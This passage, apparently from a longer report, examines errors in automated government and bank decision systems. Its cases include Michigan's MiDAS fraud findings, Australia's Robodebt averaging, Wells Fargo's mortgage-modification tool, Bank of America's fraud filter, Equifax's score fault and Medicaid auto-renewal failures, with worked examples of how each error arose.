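Daniels had already cancelled the contract in 2009, after lost documents, long phone waits and too many errors in food stamp and Medicaid cases. The state took charge of the remaining contractors and gradually brought in what it called a "hybrid" system, with more face-to-face help from caseworkers. The state and IBM sued each other. A trial court sided with IBM, but in 2016 the state's Supreme Court held that the company had breached the contract, as WFYI's *Indiana Supreme Court Rules In IBM Welfare Case* (2016) reported.

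### How Michigan turned a wage report into a fraud finding

Indiana's letters stopped people's benefits. Michigan's letters accused people of fraud and fined them, often years after they had stopped claiming.

Unemployment in Michigan had peaked at 15.3 per cent in the recession, and by 2010 the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion, according to Carr in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*. State auditors had found that the agency might have missed millions of dollars in overpayments and had not collected fraud penalties for more than three years. In October 2013 it launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which could take a fraud case from the first suspicion to the seizure of a tax refund.

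The dissenting judge in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, a 2023 federal appeals ruling reproduced on FindLaw, described the process in detail. A case usually began when a former employer objected to a claim, or when MiDAS found a mismatch between benefits and the wages employers had reported.

Employers reported wages quarterly, while claimants had to report their earnings weekly. To compare the two, MiDAS divided the quarter's wages by 13. In the judge's example, a woman draws benefits in January, finds a job and earns $1,300 in March. MiDAS treats her as having earned $100 in every week of the quarter, including the weeks in January when she truthfully reported nothing.

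Her report and the employer's were both correct, but they measured different things, unlike the two records of a share trade. MiDAS therefore compared her weekly reports with weekly figures that nobody had recorded.

The system then sent the claimant a questionnaire in which the word "fraud" did not appear. It asked whether she had intentionally provided false information, and then why she believed she was entitled to benefits. MiDAS ignored a "No" to the first question. The second was multiple choice, and the answer decided the case:

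| Claimant's response | MiDAS's decision |
|---|---|
| Needed the money | Fraud |
| Someone else reported or filed for the claimant | Fraud |
| Had not yet been paid when reporting | Overpaid by mistake |
| Reported net pay instead of gross pay | Overpaid by mistake |
| Did not understand how to report | Overpaid by mistake |
| Thought the employer reported the earnings | Overpaid by mistake |
| Other | Case leaves the automatic process |
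| No reply in time | Fraud |

Someone who had lost her job could honestly tick "I needed the money". She could also write an explanation, but MiDAS ignored it unless she ticked "Other" as well.

### Silence as proof of intent

Federal investigators found that most of the automatic fraud findings resulted from people not replying to a questionnaire. They normally had ten days to reply, and many had little chance of doing so. MiDAS searched six years of past claims, so it sent questionnaires to people who had long since found work, moved house or stopped checking their online benefit accounts. Thousands of letters came back as undeliverable, and the agency did not follow them up.

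Patti Jo Cahoo drew benefits in the first half of 2013 and had chosen to receive notices online. In May 2014 MiDAS posted a questionnaire to her account and emailed her to check it. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, she said she had not known about the questionnaire, but admitted periodically deleting the agency's emails because she was no longer claiming. Because she had not replied, the agency found a year later that she had committed fraud.

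Failure to reply is weak evidence of fraud when so many honest people have a reason not to answer. Suppose MiDAS flags 1,000 people, of whom 100 have lied. If 80 per cent of the liars and 60 per cent of the others fail to reply, the agency's rule would treat 80 liars and 540 honest people as frauds. Only 13 per cent of those 620 people have lied, compared with 10 per cent of everyone flagged.

MiDAS usually made these decisions at night. It then sent three notices, two of which had the same title and form number but different contents. Claimants had 30 days to protest. Most faced a penalty of four times the benefits in question, on top of repayment and interest of 1 per cent a month. Cahoo's penalty was $28,380 on benefits of $7,095.

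If a claimant did not pay, MiDAS began intercepting her tax refunds, and the agency could then take part of her wages. Kristen Mendyk, whose notices went to an old address, lost $5,983.71 this way between 2014 and 2016. Some people learned of the finding only when the money disappeared. The notices gave a telephone number for questions, but state auditors found that the agency left more than 90 per cent of calls to it unanswered.

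According to the district court, Michigan's agency wrote the logic trees (branching sets of if/then rules) and its contractor FAST Enterprises coded them. Citron's worry that programmers change a policy by accident therefore doesn't fit Michigan well. Another contractor, CSG Government Solutions, had recommended averaging wages when neither the employer nor the claimant gave better information, and wanted staff to be less reluctant to find fraud. But CSG had also advised the agency to say clearly on the form that it concerned fraud, and to have an examiner review each decision that MiDAS recommended. The agency adopted the averaging but neither safeguard.

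### How many findings were wrong

The best-known figure for MiDAS is an error rate of 93 per cent. FOX 17 (2016) reported it as the result of the agency's own review, though some court documents attribute it to the state's Auditor General. The agency re-examined 22,427 findings that the computer made alone and overturned 20,965 of them (Associated Press, 2017).

The agency then extended the review to cases in which its staff had played some part. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gave interim results for these in May 2017, and Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gave the final count that August. The groups in this table overlap, so they cannot be added together:

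| Fraud findings | Cases reviewed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone, 2016 review | 22,427 | 93% |
| Some staff involvement, interim result | 14,454 | 47.5% |
| Computer alone, final count | 40,195 | 85% |
| Referred to an investigator, final count | 22,589 | 44% |
| All unappealed cases, final count | 62,784 | 70% |

The 85 per cent is probably lower than the 93 per cent because the final count covered more cases. If the first 22,427 are all among the 40,195, the agency must have reversed about 74 per cent of the other 17,768. It did not explain why it reversed a smaller share of these. It may have moved some cases from one category to the other, since the group with staff involvement fell from about 28,000 in early 2017 to 22,589 by August.

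It was not always clear whether a person had decided a case. An agency witness testified that an examiner had made the fraud findings against Mendyk. But the system's log listed the final stages of her case as "batch", the label for an automatic step. The system completed those stages within seconds, between 8 pm and 1 am.

The lower reversal rate for investigated cases does not show that investigators halved the errors, because they handled different cases. Staff who made fraud findings could also use the same logic trees as the computer. In the interim results, 72 per cent of reversals in cases with staff involvement were due to wage averaging, a method that the US Department of Labor had since disallowed.

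The agency counted 49,910 people, which is lower than the number of cases because some people had more than one. MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017) applies that figure to the 62,784 unappealed cases, but the agency's wording suggests that it also covers 4,955 cases that went to appeal. People appealed only about 7 per cent of the combined 67,739 fraud findings. According to state auditors, judges upheld just 8 per cent of the computer's findings on appeal.

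### Wrongly accused, but perhaps overpaid

The state argued that most people whose fraud findings it reversed had been overpaid but had not meant to cheat. That is possible, and it would affect whether they owed repayment, but it would not justify the fraud findings or the fourfold penalties, because MiDAS could not tell whether a claimant intended to mislead anyone.

The reversals do not show how many people owed money. The agency reversed an averaging case unless the employer supplied a week-by-week breakdown of wages, which it said employers were often reluctant to do. Some of these claimants had probably worked in weeks when they reported nothing, and others had been truthful. The 93 and 85 per cent rates are therefore the shares of fraud findings that the state could not support. The agency had established that there was no overpayment in only 5 per cent of the interim reversals.

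Michigan stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015. Michigan Public (2016) reported that the governor's office argued the following year that state law barred it from reopening cases more than a year old, but Sander Levin, a Michigan congressman, said the US Department of Labor disagreed. The state eventually agreed to refund $20.8 million and dropped criminal charges against 186 people, according to WKAR (2017).

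The State of Michigan's announcement *State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds* (2019) describes the $20.8 million as refunds to nearly 40,000 residents. That count probably includes many people whose fraud findings the state reversed but who had paid nothing. In the interim results, only 13 per cent of reversed cases involved a refund, and in many of the others the agency had never collected the penalty.

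### Three lawsuits and a new system

Claimants sought different remedies in different courts. In early 2017, the agency settled a federal case by agreeing to end collections and review past findings, without paying damages.

In 2022 Michigan agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action in the state courts, but only people from whom it had first taken money on or after 9 March 2015 could share in it (State of Michigan, 2022). The lawyers listed about 8,100 eligible people, according to the Detroit Free Press' *Court OKs $20M settlement in unemployment false fraud suit* (2023). About 3,200 had joined by the time a judge gave final approval in January 2024, Bridge Michigan reported, which works out to roughly $6,250 each before legal fees. Neither count is an estimate of how many people MiDAS wrongly accused.

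The main question in the third case, brought by Cahoo, Mendyk and others, was when the state had deprived them of something, because the Constitution requires notice and a chance to be heard before that happens. The majority in the 2023 appeal held that the state had taken nothing until it seized money or refused new benefits, months or years after the notices. By then, the claimants had had 30 days to protest and several levels of appeal. No earlier case clearly showed that this was inadequate, so two agency supervisors were immune from damages.

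The dissenting judge argued that the loss occurred at the fraud finding itself, which created the debt and the penalty. On that view, the claimants' only warning was the questionnaire, which did not tell them what they were accused of. Her reading seems closer to how the process worked for people who never saw the notices. Even the majority wrote that MiDAS was "difficult to defend as a matter of policy" and that a program should not make findings about intent.

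Michigan has since prohibited fraud findings based solely on discrepancies that a computer identifies. The agency says trained staff now investigate each case and contact the claimant or employer if they need more information. But the plaintiffs in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc* alleged that the staff exercised no more discretion than MiDAS had, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's summary of their complaint.

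The agency also replaced its director and chose a $78 million successor to MiDAS, which it expected to be fully working by 2025. Before the replacement arrived, auditors found that the agency had set at least 49.4 per cent of fraud penalties too low over a 20-month period, possibly missing $840 million, because it had not programmed the software correctly, according to Michigan Capitol Confidential.

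In Arkansas, litigation over cuts to disabled people's home care also revealed a coding error in the program that decided how many hours they received. In Michigan, by contrast, the agency had chosen averaging as a policy, and the software carried it out as intended. Testing a program against its specification can find a coding error, but MiDAS could have passed that test and still accused the wrong people.

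### Robodebt and the average fortnight

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, also relied on averaging, but over longer periods. It compared people's benefit records with their income for the tax year. Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, so the scheme divided that income evenly across the fortnights.

Suppose a woman earns A$13,000 in the first half of the year, loses her job and spends the second half on benefit:

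| | Fortnights 1 to 13 | Fortnights 14 to 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged earnings per fortnight | A$500 | A$500 |
| On benefit | No | Yes |

She correctly reported no earnings while on benefit, but averaging makes it look as if she earned A$500 every fortnight. Under a hypothetical rule that cut her benefit by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100, she would appear to have been overpaid by A$200 a fortnight. Over 13 fortnights, that makes a false debt of A$2,600.

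Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount all year. But people often claim benefits because their earnings have stopped or become irregular, so the method is least reliable for the people it was used on. It can also miss real overpayments. If the woman had secretly earned A$1,000 in one fortnight while on benefit, the average would show only about half of it.

The annual total alone does not show when she earned the money. It is a reason to ask her or her employer for payslips, which might reveal an overpayment or explain the difference. Robodebt treated the average as evidence of a debt and left recipients to prove they did not owe it.

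About 450,000 people were affected, according to Garbutt-Young's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*. Some fell into extreme debt or went without food. Two men, Rhys Cauzzo and Jarrad Madgwick, took their own lives after receiving debt notices, and their mothers later told the court about their sons.

A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with strong legal powers, examined the scheme after the government had ended it. The Daily Aus' *Govt makes $475 million settlement for Robodebt victims* reports that the commission's final report criticised officials for giving "little thought" to the effect on welfare recipients. Garbutt-Young adds that the inquiry revealed officials' attempts to mislead earlier investigations. The case therefore differed from an ordinary computer error, because people inside the government had helped to hide the problem.

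The Commission's evidence also reopened the question of compensation. News reports put the first settlement, reached in 2020, at A$1.8 billion, but most of that was money the government refunded or stopped demanding. The extra payments, which Services Australia's *Robodebt class action settlement* describes as similar to interest, came to about A$112 million. The claimants' lawyers appealed against the settlement in September 2024.

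On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved another A$475 million in compensation, plus up to A$73.5 million for legal and administrative costs. About 125,000 people had registered, which works out to an average of about A$3,800 each. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the lawyers expected to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027. People who asked for an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028, nearly nine years after the scheme ended.

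### Who had to prove the case

Indiana, Michigan and Australia all made it easy for the agency to decide against someone and hard for that person to prevent it. An Indiana applicant had to make sure that every document arrived, a Michigan claimant had to answer an accusation she might not have seen, and an Australian had to find old payslips. Medicaid renewals raise a similar problem when the agency does not get a form back.

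Michigan's agency complained that employers often would not supply weekly wage records, even when the state asked for them. A former employee would presumably have had even more trouble getting them, especially for a job she had left six years earlier.

A false fraud finding was harder to recognise as an error than a bad loan, because it brought in a penalty instead of losing money. Michigan's penalty fund grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), and legislators used $10 million of it to help balance the state budget. An agency looking for fraud could easily have taken the rise as a sign of success.

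Australia's government had gone further and counted Robodebt's expected savings in its budget before the scheme had raised the debts. Stopping it would then have left the government with a budget shortfall and an embarrassing failure to explain. The evidence for Michigan is weaker. Carr says the state wanted MiDAS to raise revenue, but the use of the penalty fund shows only that politicians came to rely on the money once it was available.

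The agencies also dropped human checks before they knew how well the replacement worked, much as Wall Street firms had dropped their old records in the 1960s. Indiana removed the caseworkers who might have noticed that a cooperative applicant was missing one document. Michigan removed the examiner from many fraud findings against its own consultant's advice.

Keeping the examiner would have helped only if the examiner could depart from the rule. Michigan's staff could phone a claimant or ask an employer for weekly wages, but an examiner who only followed the logic tree would still have had to record an unanswered questionnaire as fraud.

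## 2010 to 2022: errors in automated decisions by banks and lenders

Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, had a reasonable policy, but its software put a wrong number into the calculation, unlike Michigan's software, which carried out a bad policy as the agency intended.

The US Treasury started the Home Affordable Modification Program (HAMP) in 2009 for homeowners who had fallen behind on their mortgages. A participating bank had to offer easier loan terms to borrowers who qualified, and the government paid it $1,000 for each permanent modification. According to Gibbs Law Group's *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2019), filed for borrowers who sued Wells Fargo, a modification typically lowered the monthly payment to 31 per cent of the borrower's income.

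### How a small error changed the answer

Wells Fargo used an underwriting tool to decide which borrowers qualified for a mortgage modification under HAMP. One input was the attorneys' fees for the borrower's pending foreclosure, and HAMP limited how much of these fees the bank could count. In *Hernandez v. Wells Fargo Bank, N.A.* (2022), in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, borrowers alleged that the tool added the limit to the actual fees instead of capping them at the limit. The bank used the inflated fees only to test whether borrowers qualified and never charged them to anyone.

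Suppose a borrower earns $3,000 a month and owes $303,000 plus $2,500 in attorneys' fees, and the limit on fees is $3,000. In a simplified version of the test, she qualifies if her monthly payment at 2 per cent interest over 40 years would be no more than 31 per cent of her monthly income, or $930.

| | Correct fees | Overstated fees |
|---|---|---|
| Loan and missed payments | $303,000 | $303,000 |
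| Attorneys' fees | $2,500 | $5,500 |
| Total | $305,500 | $308,500 |
| Monthly payment | $925 | $934 |
| Result | Qualifies | Refused |

The tool overstates her debt by about 1 per cent and her payment by $9, so she loses the modification. The error changes the result only for borrowers whose correct payment is within $9 of the limit. A borrower whose correct payment is $800 would still pass, and one at $1,000 would fail anyway.

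Another fault at the same bank rarely led to a wrong refusal. In 2016 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, found that a Wells Fargo loan tool had miscalculated escrow, the money a bank collects for property tax and insurance. The tool got 76,720 accounts wrong between March 2013 and October 2014, which led to about 184 wrong refusals, or one for every 417 affected accounts.

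In its *Consent Order* (2022) against Wells Fargo, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer lending, described how the bank handled the error with attorneys' fees. Wells Fargo learned of the problem in late 2013 and concluded that it did not affect anyone's chances of a modification. The bank tried to correct the calculation anyway, but discovered in March 2018 that it had not succeeded.

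If the fault changed one result in 417, reviewers checking 100 affected files would have had a 79 per cent chance of finding no wrong refusals. Rerunning every old case with the correct fees and counting the decisions that change is more reliable.

### From 625 borrowers to 3,200 accounts

Wells Fargo first disclosed the error in August 2018, after an internal review. Fortune (2018) reported that the bank had set aside $8 million for compensation. The count then kept growing:

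| Date | Wrongly refused | Foreclosures |
|---|---|---|
| August 2018 | About 625 borrowers | About 400 |
| November 2018 | About 870 borrowers | About 545 |
| Late 2020 | Not updated | 741 more borrowers identified |
| December 2022 | About 3,200 accounts | Not given separately |

The first disclosure covered an error that the bank said it had corrected in October 2015. Wells Fargo's *Form 10-Q* (2018), filed in November, also disclosed related errors in the maximum allowable fees, which had continued until 30 April 2018. The 741 borrowers came to light shortly after a court had approved a settlement for 505 people, then thought to be the whole group. The CFPB's figure covers all accounts with an incorrect outcome, including those where the borrower kept the home.

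The CFPB also found that between 2013 and 2018 Wells Fargo had failed to consider about 190 borrowers for a different kind of modification because it had wrongly identified them as dead.

The bank apologised, but its spokesman Tom Goyda said there was "not a 100% clear cause and effect relationship" between the error and the foreclosures (*Wells Fargo Improperly Foreclosed on 400 Homeowners*, CPA Practice Advisor, 2018, reprinted from the *Los Angeles Times*). He had a point, since some borrowers would probably have defaulted again even on easier terms, and about 325 of the 870 in the November count avoided foreclosure without a modification. But nobody can now tell which of the others would have kept their homes, because the bank never gave them the lower payments.

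Alicia Hernandez, after whom the lawsuit is named, lost her New Jersey condominium in 2015. Three years later the bank wrote to her, blaming a miscalculation, and enclosed a cheque for about $15,000.

### Bank of America's fraud filter

Wells Fargo's tool had an error in a calculation that was worth doing, whereas Bank of America stopped doing the work needed for a correct decision.

During the pandemic the bank paid unemployment benefits onto prepaid debit cards for 12 states. The states decided who was eligible, and the bank ran the accounts. If a cardholder reported a withdrawal she had not authorised, federal law required the bank to investigate in good faith. An investigator might compare the location of the withdrawal with where she lived, check the cash machine's camera footage or contact her.

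Reports of unauthorised transactions surged in the summer of 2020. The CFPB's *Consent Order* (2022) against Bank of America describes how the bank responded by running these reports, from 28 September, through an automated filter with three indicators of fraud. If a report met any one of them, the bank automatically rejected it and normally froze the account. A real victim of theft therefore lost the stolen money and could not reach what was left or receive new benefits in the account.

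The bank had reason to expect mistakes, because the filter made the volume of accounts manageable by omitting a detailed review. In an internal presentation that month, the bank acknowledged that deciding whether an account was fraudulent required such a review, "which given the volume, is unmanageable".

Bank of America also applied the filter to old cases in California. It had already investigated more than 11,000 reports and given the cardholders permanent credits between April and September 2020, but it then reversed those credits. Until at least December 2021, it corrected a reversal only if the cardholder asked.

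Freezes were also hard to correct. The bank wrote to Californians to reject their reports but did not mention that it had also frozen their accounts. From December 2020 it sent a separate letter about the freeze several days later, but some people never received one. To regain access, Californians generally had to prove their identity to the state's employment department, which the bank had not told about the filter. In July 2020 the department had about 1,400 staff for 6.7 million calls a week. In August it answered and resolved only 1 per cent of calls.

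The bank made exceptions for people whose complaints reached its executives through a politician, a lawyer, a legal aid group or the press. Others waited weeks or months. Some missed bills, and some faced eviction, foreclosure or the loss of a car.

In March 2021 the bank replaced freezes with blocks, which cardholders could lift by proving their identity to the bank itself. It continued to reject reports on the filter's result alone until 8 June. By then it had wrongly rejected about 188,000 reports nationwide, and had used the filter alone to decide reports from more than 100,000 cardholders. The CFPB did not publish the number of correct rejections, so the filter's error rate is unknown.

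In July 2022 the CFPB fined Bank of America $100 million, and the OCC (2022) fined it another $125 million. The bank also had to repay the money it had wrongly refused to return, pay a lump sum for the harm from each freeze or block, and consider claims for larger losses individually. It may no longer reject a report or freeze an unemployment-benefit account solely because of an automated filter. The bank agreed to the CFPB's order without admitting or denying the findings, as Wells Fargo did with its own.

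Requiring an employee to review the decision would not have been enough by itself. From at least 2011 to October 2016, Wells Fargo's fraud system flagged ordinary deposit accounts for employees to review. If the bank then believed that one deposit was fraudulent, it typically froze all of the customer's accounts, including money unrelated to that deposit. The CFPB found that the freezes affected more than a million customers, who waited at least two weeks on average to get their money back. Wells Fargo eventually held only the suspect deposit where that was enough to prevent further fraud. This reduced the harm from a mistaken suspicion, even if the fraud system made as many mistakes as before.

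### One wrong score, many lenders

The faults at both banks affected those banks' own customers. Equifax, one of the three major American credit bureaus, supplies scores to lenders across the country, so a fault in its system can affect many lenders' decisions at once.

Between 17 March and 6 April 2022, a coding fault on an old Equifax server caused the company to miscalculate some credit scores. Money's *Credit Score Snafu* cites reports that wrong scores went to lenders including JPMorgan Chase, Wells Fargo and Ally, and that some were more than 20 points too high or too low. Such errors could lead a lender's software to refuse a good applicant or approve a bad one, even if the software itself was working correctly.

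On the invented scorecard for car loans, where the odds of repayment double with every 20 points, a 25-point error changes the estimated odds by a factor of about 2.4. An applicant far above the cut-off would still get the loan. As at Wells Fargo, people close to a limit were the most likely to get the wrong decision, although a wrong score could also change an approved applicant's interest rate.

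Freddie Mac told its clients on 1 June that about 12 per cent of the scores released in that period might have been wrong, according to KSL NewsRadio's *Equifax issued wrong credit scores for millions of consumers*. Equifax (2022) said that fewer than 300,000 consumers had a shift of 25 points or more. Fortune (2022) reported that the *Wall Street Journal* put the number of people with wrong scores in the millions. If at least two million people had wrong scores, no more than 15 per cent of them had a shift that large. That would be at most roughly 2 per cent of everyone scored, if the 12 per cent figure applies to people as well as to scores.

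Even a large shift did not always change a lender's decision, and Equifax's initial analysis suggested that it seldom had. Mortgage lenders usually get scores from all three bureaus and use the middle one, which limits the effect of one wrong score. A lender that buys only one score lacks this protection. Suppose an applicant's correct scores are 690, 700 and 710. If Equifax wrongly reports the 700 as 675, the middle score becomes 690, a drop of 10 points instead of 25.

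Applicants had little chance of spotting the fault. The information in their credit reports was correct and only the calculation based on it was wrong, so someone who was refused a loan and checked her report would have found nothing to dispute.

Equifax fixed the code on 6 April, but this could not reverse decisions lenders had already made. Each lender had to find its affected applications and work out whether a correct score would have changed the decision. Freddie Mac's alert came eight weeks after the repair, and the story did not become widely known until August. In a statement that month, Equifax said it was working with lenders to find out who had been affected, and that moving the system to its newer cloud servers would help it catch similar faults. The statement included no offer of compensation to consumers.

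### Pandemic loans with a public guarantee

The speed of the Paycheck Protection Program of 2020 and 2021 made false approvals the greater danger. The federal government guaranteed loans to small businesses and forgave them if the owners spent the money mainly on wages. Lenders could largely rely on what applicants certified about their businesses, so online lenders could approve applications with little or no individual review. Prosecutors have since charged many people with inventing businesses or payrolls to get the money.

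An ordinary lender that approves a false application loses its own money. Here the government carried the credit risk and also paid the lender a fee. Suppose a lender earns $1,000 for making a $20,000 loan, 5 per cent of applications are false, and a $50 check on each application would catch them all. For every 100 applications, the lender would spend $5,000 on checks and lose $5,000 in fees on the five loans it refused. The checks would leave the lender $10,000 worse off, even though they would save the public $105,000 in loans and fees.

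Automation also had benefits. *Legacy Lending Relationships and Credit Rationing* (2025), which reviews research on the programme, cites a study by Howell and colleagues (2024) that found online and highly automated lenders more likely to serve minority-owned firms. These lenders also made smaller loans. A bank that served its existing customers first could easily leave out a small firm that had never borrowed, but an online lender had no such list of customers to serve first.

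Other studies in the same review also suggest that existing relationships mattered. Li and Strahan (2021) found that banks with more small-business relationships supplied more of the loans, and Atkins, Cook and Seamans (2022) found that Black-owned firms received smaller loans than otherwise similar firms. Minority-owned firms may have gone to online lenders because they had no bank relationship or expected a bank to turn them away, so these findings do not prove that software judged applicants more fairly than bank staff did. Either way, slower checks on every application would have delayed money for honest firms that needed it to pay staff.

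### Who bore the loss

When a business obtained one of these loans falsely and did not repay it, taxpayers bore the loss. They could absorb any single loan, but none of them had a personal reason to notice it. When Equifax reported the wrong score, the lender took on a risk it had not priced if the score was too high, and the applicant paid more or went without the loan if it was too low.

Wells Fargo's borrowers and Bank of America's cardholders suffered losses immediately but got compensation only later, if the bank identified them. Wells Fargo's first $8 million averaged $12,800 for each of 625 borrowers. By 2022 the bank was providing about $77.2 million for 3,200 accounts, or roughly $24,000 each. Larger totals for the same CFPB order, such as the $1.7 billion penalty, also cover the bank's failures in car loans and deposit accounts.

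The 505 borrowers in the first settlement shared $18.5 million before legal costs, but they and Wells Fargo disagreed about how to value the loss of a home. The borrowers' expert estimated their maximum loss at $50 million, counting both the equity they had lost and the extra cost of renting a similar home. Wells Fargo argued that only the equity counted, which the same expert put at up to $22.9 million. The settlement therefore equalled 37 per cent of the maximum loss if the extra rent is included, and about 80 per cent if it is not.

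The judge at first dismissed the borrowers' contract claim because the duty to offer modifications came from HAMP and similar programmes, not from their mortgage contracts. He let them try again after they produced evidence that the bank treated a modification as a way to cure a default. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California later approved a second settlement, worth $21.9 million, for 740 of the borrowers whom the bank had originally missed.

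Wells Fargo lost too little from the error for the loss to serve as a warning. Even if all 3,200 accounts had qualified for HAMP's $1,000 payment, the bank would have missed out on only $3.2 million over about seven years.

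## 2014 to 2026: automatic Medicaid renewals

Federal rules let a state's computer renew a person's Medicaid coverage by itself. If the computer cannot confirm that she still qualifies, the state must ask her for information before dropping her, whereas Wells Fargo's mortgage tool could refuse a borrower without asking her anything.

### Renewal without a form

States have normally checked once a year that each person on Medicaid still qualifies. Since 2014 they have had to start with the data they already hold, which is called ex parte renewal. *Understanding Medicaid Ex Parte Renewals During the Unwinding* (Corallo and Tolbert, 2023) lists the usual sources: state wage and tax databases, federal tax data, and the records of other benefit programmes such as SNAP (formerly food stamps).

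When a woman's Medicaid renewal is due, the system compares her earnings in the state's wage records with the income limit. If she is below the limit, the system renews her coverage and sends her a notice explaining why. She has to reply only if something in the notice is wrong. If the records show too much income, or nothing at all, the state sends her a form, and she loses her coverage if she does not return it. Officials call this a procedural disenrolment, because the state never established whether she still qualified.

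Indiana and Michigan also ruled against people who did not reply. Ex parte renewal protects people by removing the need to reply. Suppose 1,000 people still qualify, and 20 per cent of those sent a form fail to return it. A state that renews 700 of them automatically sends 300 forms and wrongly drops 60 people. A state that renews only 100 automatically sends 900 forms and wrongly drops 180, three times as many, even if its staff handle every returned form perfectly.

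Automatic renewal probably also produces some false approvals, since wage records can be months old and miss a recent pay rise.

States differ widely in how much they automate renewals. By October 2023, 55 per cent of the people who had kept their coverage at renewal that year had done so through ex parte renewal. The rate was 99 per cent in North Carolina and 3 per cent in Wyoming. These figures leave out everyone who lost coverage, so a state that renewed 30 people out of 100 automatically and dropped the other 70 would have a rate of 100 per cent.

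Part of the variation comes from which databases a state uses and how it combines them. Some systems also cannot automatically renew people who qualify because of age or disability, since the state may have to check their savings or assess what they can do for themselves. In March 2023, 26 states were breaking federal rules by not attempting ex parte renewal for at least some enrollees, mostly in these groups.

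### How one parent's missing form cost children their coverage

During the pandemic, states kept people on Medicaid continuously in return for extra federal money. In spring 2023 they began checking everyone's eligibility again, which officials called the "unwinding". States had to report more about their renewals, and CMS, the federal agency that oversees Medicaid, monitored the results. In August 2023 CMS found that several states were checking eligibility for whole households when they should have checked it for each person.

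The difference matters because children can stay on Medicaid at higher family incomes than their parents. Suppose the poverty line for a family of three is $25,000. A state covers adults up to 138 per cent of that, or $34,500, and children up to 200 per cent, or $50,000. The wage records show that a mother of two earns $37,500:

| | Testing each person | Testing the household |
|---|---|---|
| Mother (limit $34,500) | Gets a form | Gets a form |
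| Two children (limit $50,000) | Renewed automatically | Depend on the same form |
| If nobody returns the form | Mother loses coverage | All three lose coverage |

The state's own data showed that both children qualified. If 30 per cent of 1,000 families like this one did not return the form, 600 eligible children would lose coverage under the household test. A mother who knows she earns too much to qualify has little reason to fill in a form, so these families may be especially likely not to reply.

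Colorado's system had similarly let one relative's eligibility affect another's. Under the federal rule on renewals, if the data show that an individual qualifies, the state must renew that individual's coverage. States may give a family the same renewal date, but *CMS Reveals States Are Incorrectly Processing Ex Parte Renewals*, from Georgetown University's Center for Children and Families, explains that they may not make one member's renewal depend on another's.

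On 30 August 2023, CMS wrote to every state and gave them 14 days to check their systems. Three weeks later, CMS announced in *Coverage for Half a Million Children and Families Will Be Reinstated* (2023) that 29 states and the District of Columbia had reported the fault, and that nearly 500,000 people would get their coverage back. Nevada and Pennsylvania each identified more than 100,000 of those affected.

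The jurisdictions with the fault had to pause procedural disenrolments for the people it affected, unless they could ensure that no eligible person lost coverage because of it. They also had to repair their systems and reinstate the people they had dropped. Until the repairs were done, a state could, for example, have staff pick out the eligible children before the deadline or extend everyone's coverage for up to 12 months. A state that did not comply risked losing extra federal funding or paying penalties.

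Georgetown CCF thought the fault had probably caused wrongful terminations for a decade, though this is an informed guess, because states had published little data on ex parte renewals before the unwinding. The centre also suggested how outsiders could look for the error without seeing the code. Children have higher income limits than adults, so a state should renew a larger share of them automatically. If the two rates are the same, the state is probably testing eligibility by household instead of by person.

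### States that said they were doing it correctly

CMS relied on states to report the fault themselves. Florida and Texas attested that they checked each person's eligibility individually, yet large numbers of children were losing coverage in both states. According to Georgetown CCF's *CMS Takes Swift Action to Require States to Address Medicaid Auto-Renewal Errors*, Texas had already dropped between 500,000 and 750,000 children. In Florida and Georgia together, hundreds of thousands had lost Medicaid for procedural reasons. Georgia admitted the household error but was still working out how many people it had affected.

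Texas may well have told the truth. It renewed so few people automatically that a household test could have done little harm. Most families had to return a form whatever the data showed. Asking about one fault therefore missed the larger problem in Texas, which was too little automation.

Nobody knows how many of those children still qualified. The federal health department had projected that 74 per cent of children who lost coverage in the unwinding would still be eligible. If that held in Texas, the state had dropped between 370,000 and 555,000 eligible children. Some children who no longer qualified for Medicaid should have moved to the Children's Health Insurance Program (CHIP), which covers families with somewhat higher incomes. In the states that had a separate CHIP programme and published data, almost a million children had left Medicaid, but enrolment in separate CHIP had risen by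 only 14,000.

### The companies behind the systems

Private companies build and run many of the systems that make these decisions. The consulting firm Deloitte is the most prominent, with systems in at least ten states, including Florida, Tennessee and Texas. *Medicaid for Millions in America Hinges on Deloitte-Run Systems Plagued by Errors* (Pradhan and Liss, 2024) found from state audits, court documents and interviews that the systems had produced faulty notices, sent paperwork to the wrong addresses and frozen for hours at a time.

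Some of these problems appeared as soon as a system launched. When Kentucky launched Benefind in 2016, its newly merged systems held conflicting information, and officials had to work through a backlog of 50,000 cases by hand. Within two months, Benefind had roughly 600 known defects, according to the state auditor's report cited in an ArcaMax reprint. A senior Deloitte executive acknowledged that the launch caused frustration and concern for families and staff. Rhode Island's launch that September delayed tens of thousands of Social Security payments and led to two class actions.

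Florida's system cut off new mothers who were entitled to Medicaid. The state said that people who lost coverage had received proper notice and instructions for appealing, but three of the women got their coverage back only after going to a legal aid group, the Florida Health Justice Project. Route Fifty's *Florida’s Deloitte-run computer system cut off new moms entitled to Medicaid* (2024) reports that the group's lawyers could often restore coverage by writing directly to the agency's general counsel, an option most Floridians did not know about. Bank of America's cardholders had similarly found that people with lawyers got their problems fixed fastest. A class action over the Florida cases was awaiting judgment in November 2024.

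In August 2024 a federal judge ruled that Tennessee had unlawfully ended coverage for people who were entitled to it.

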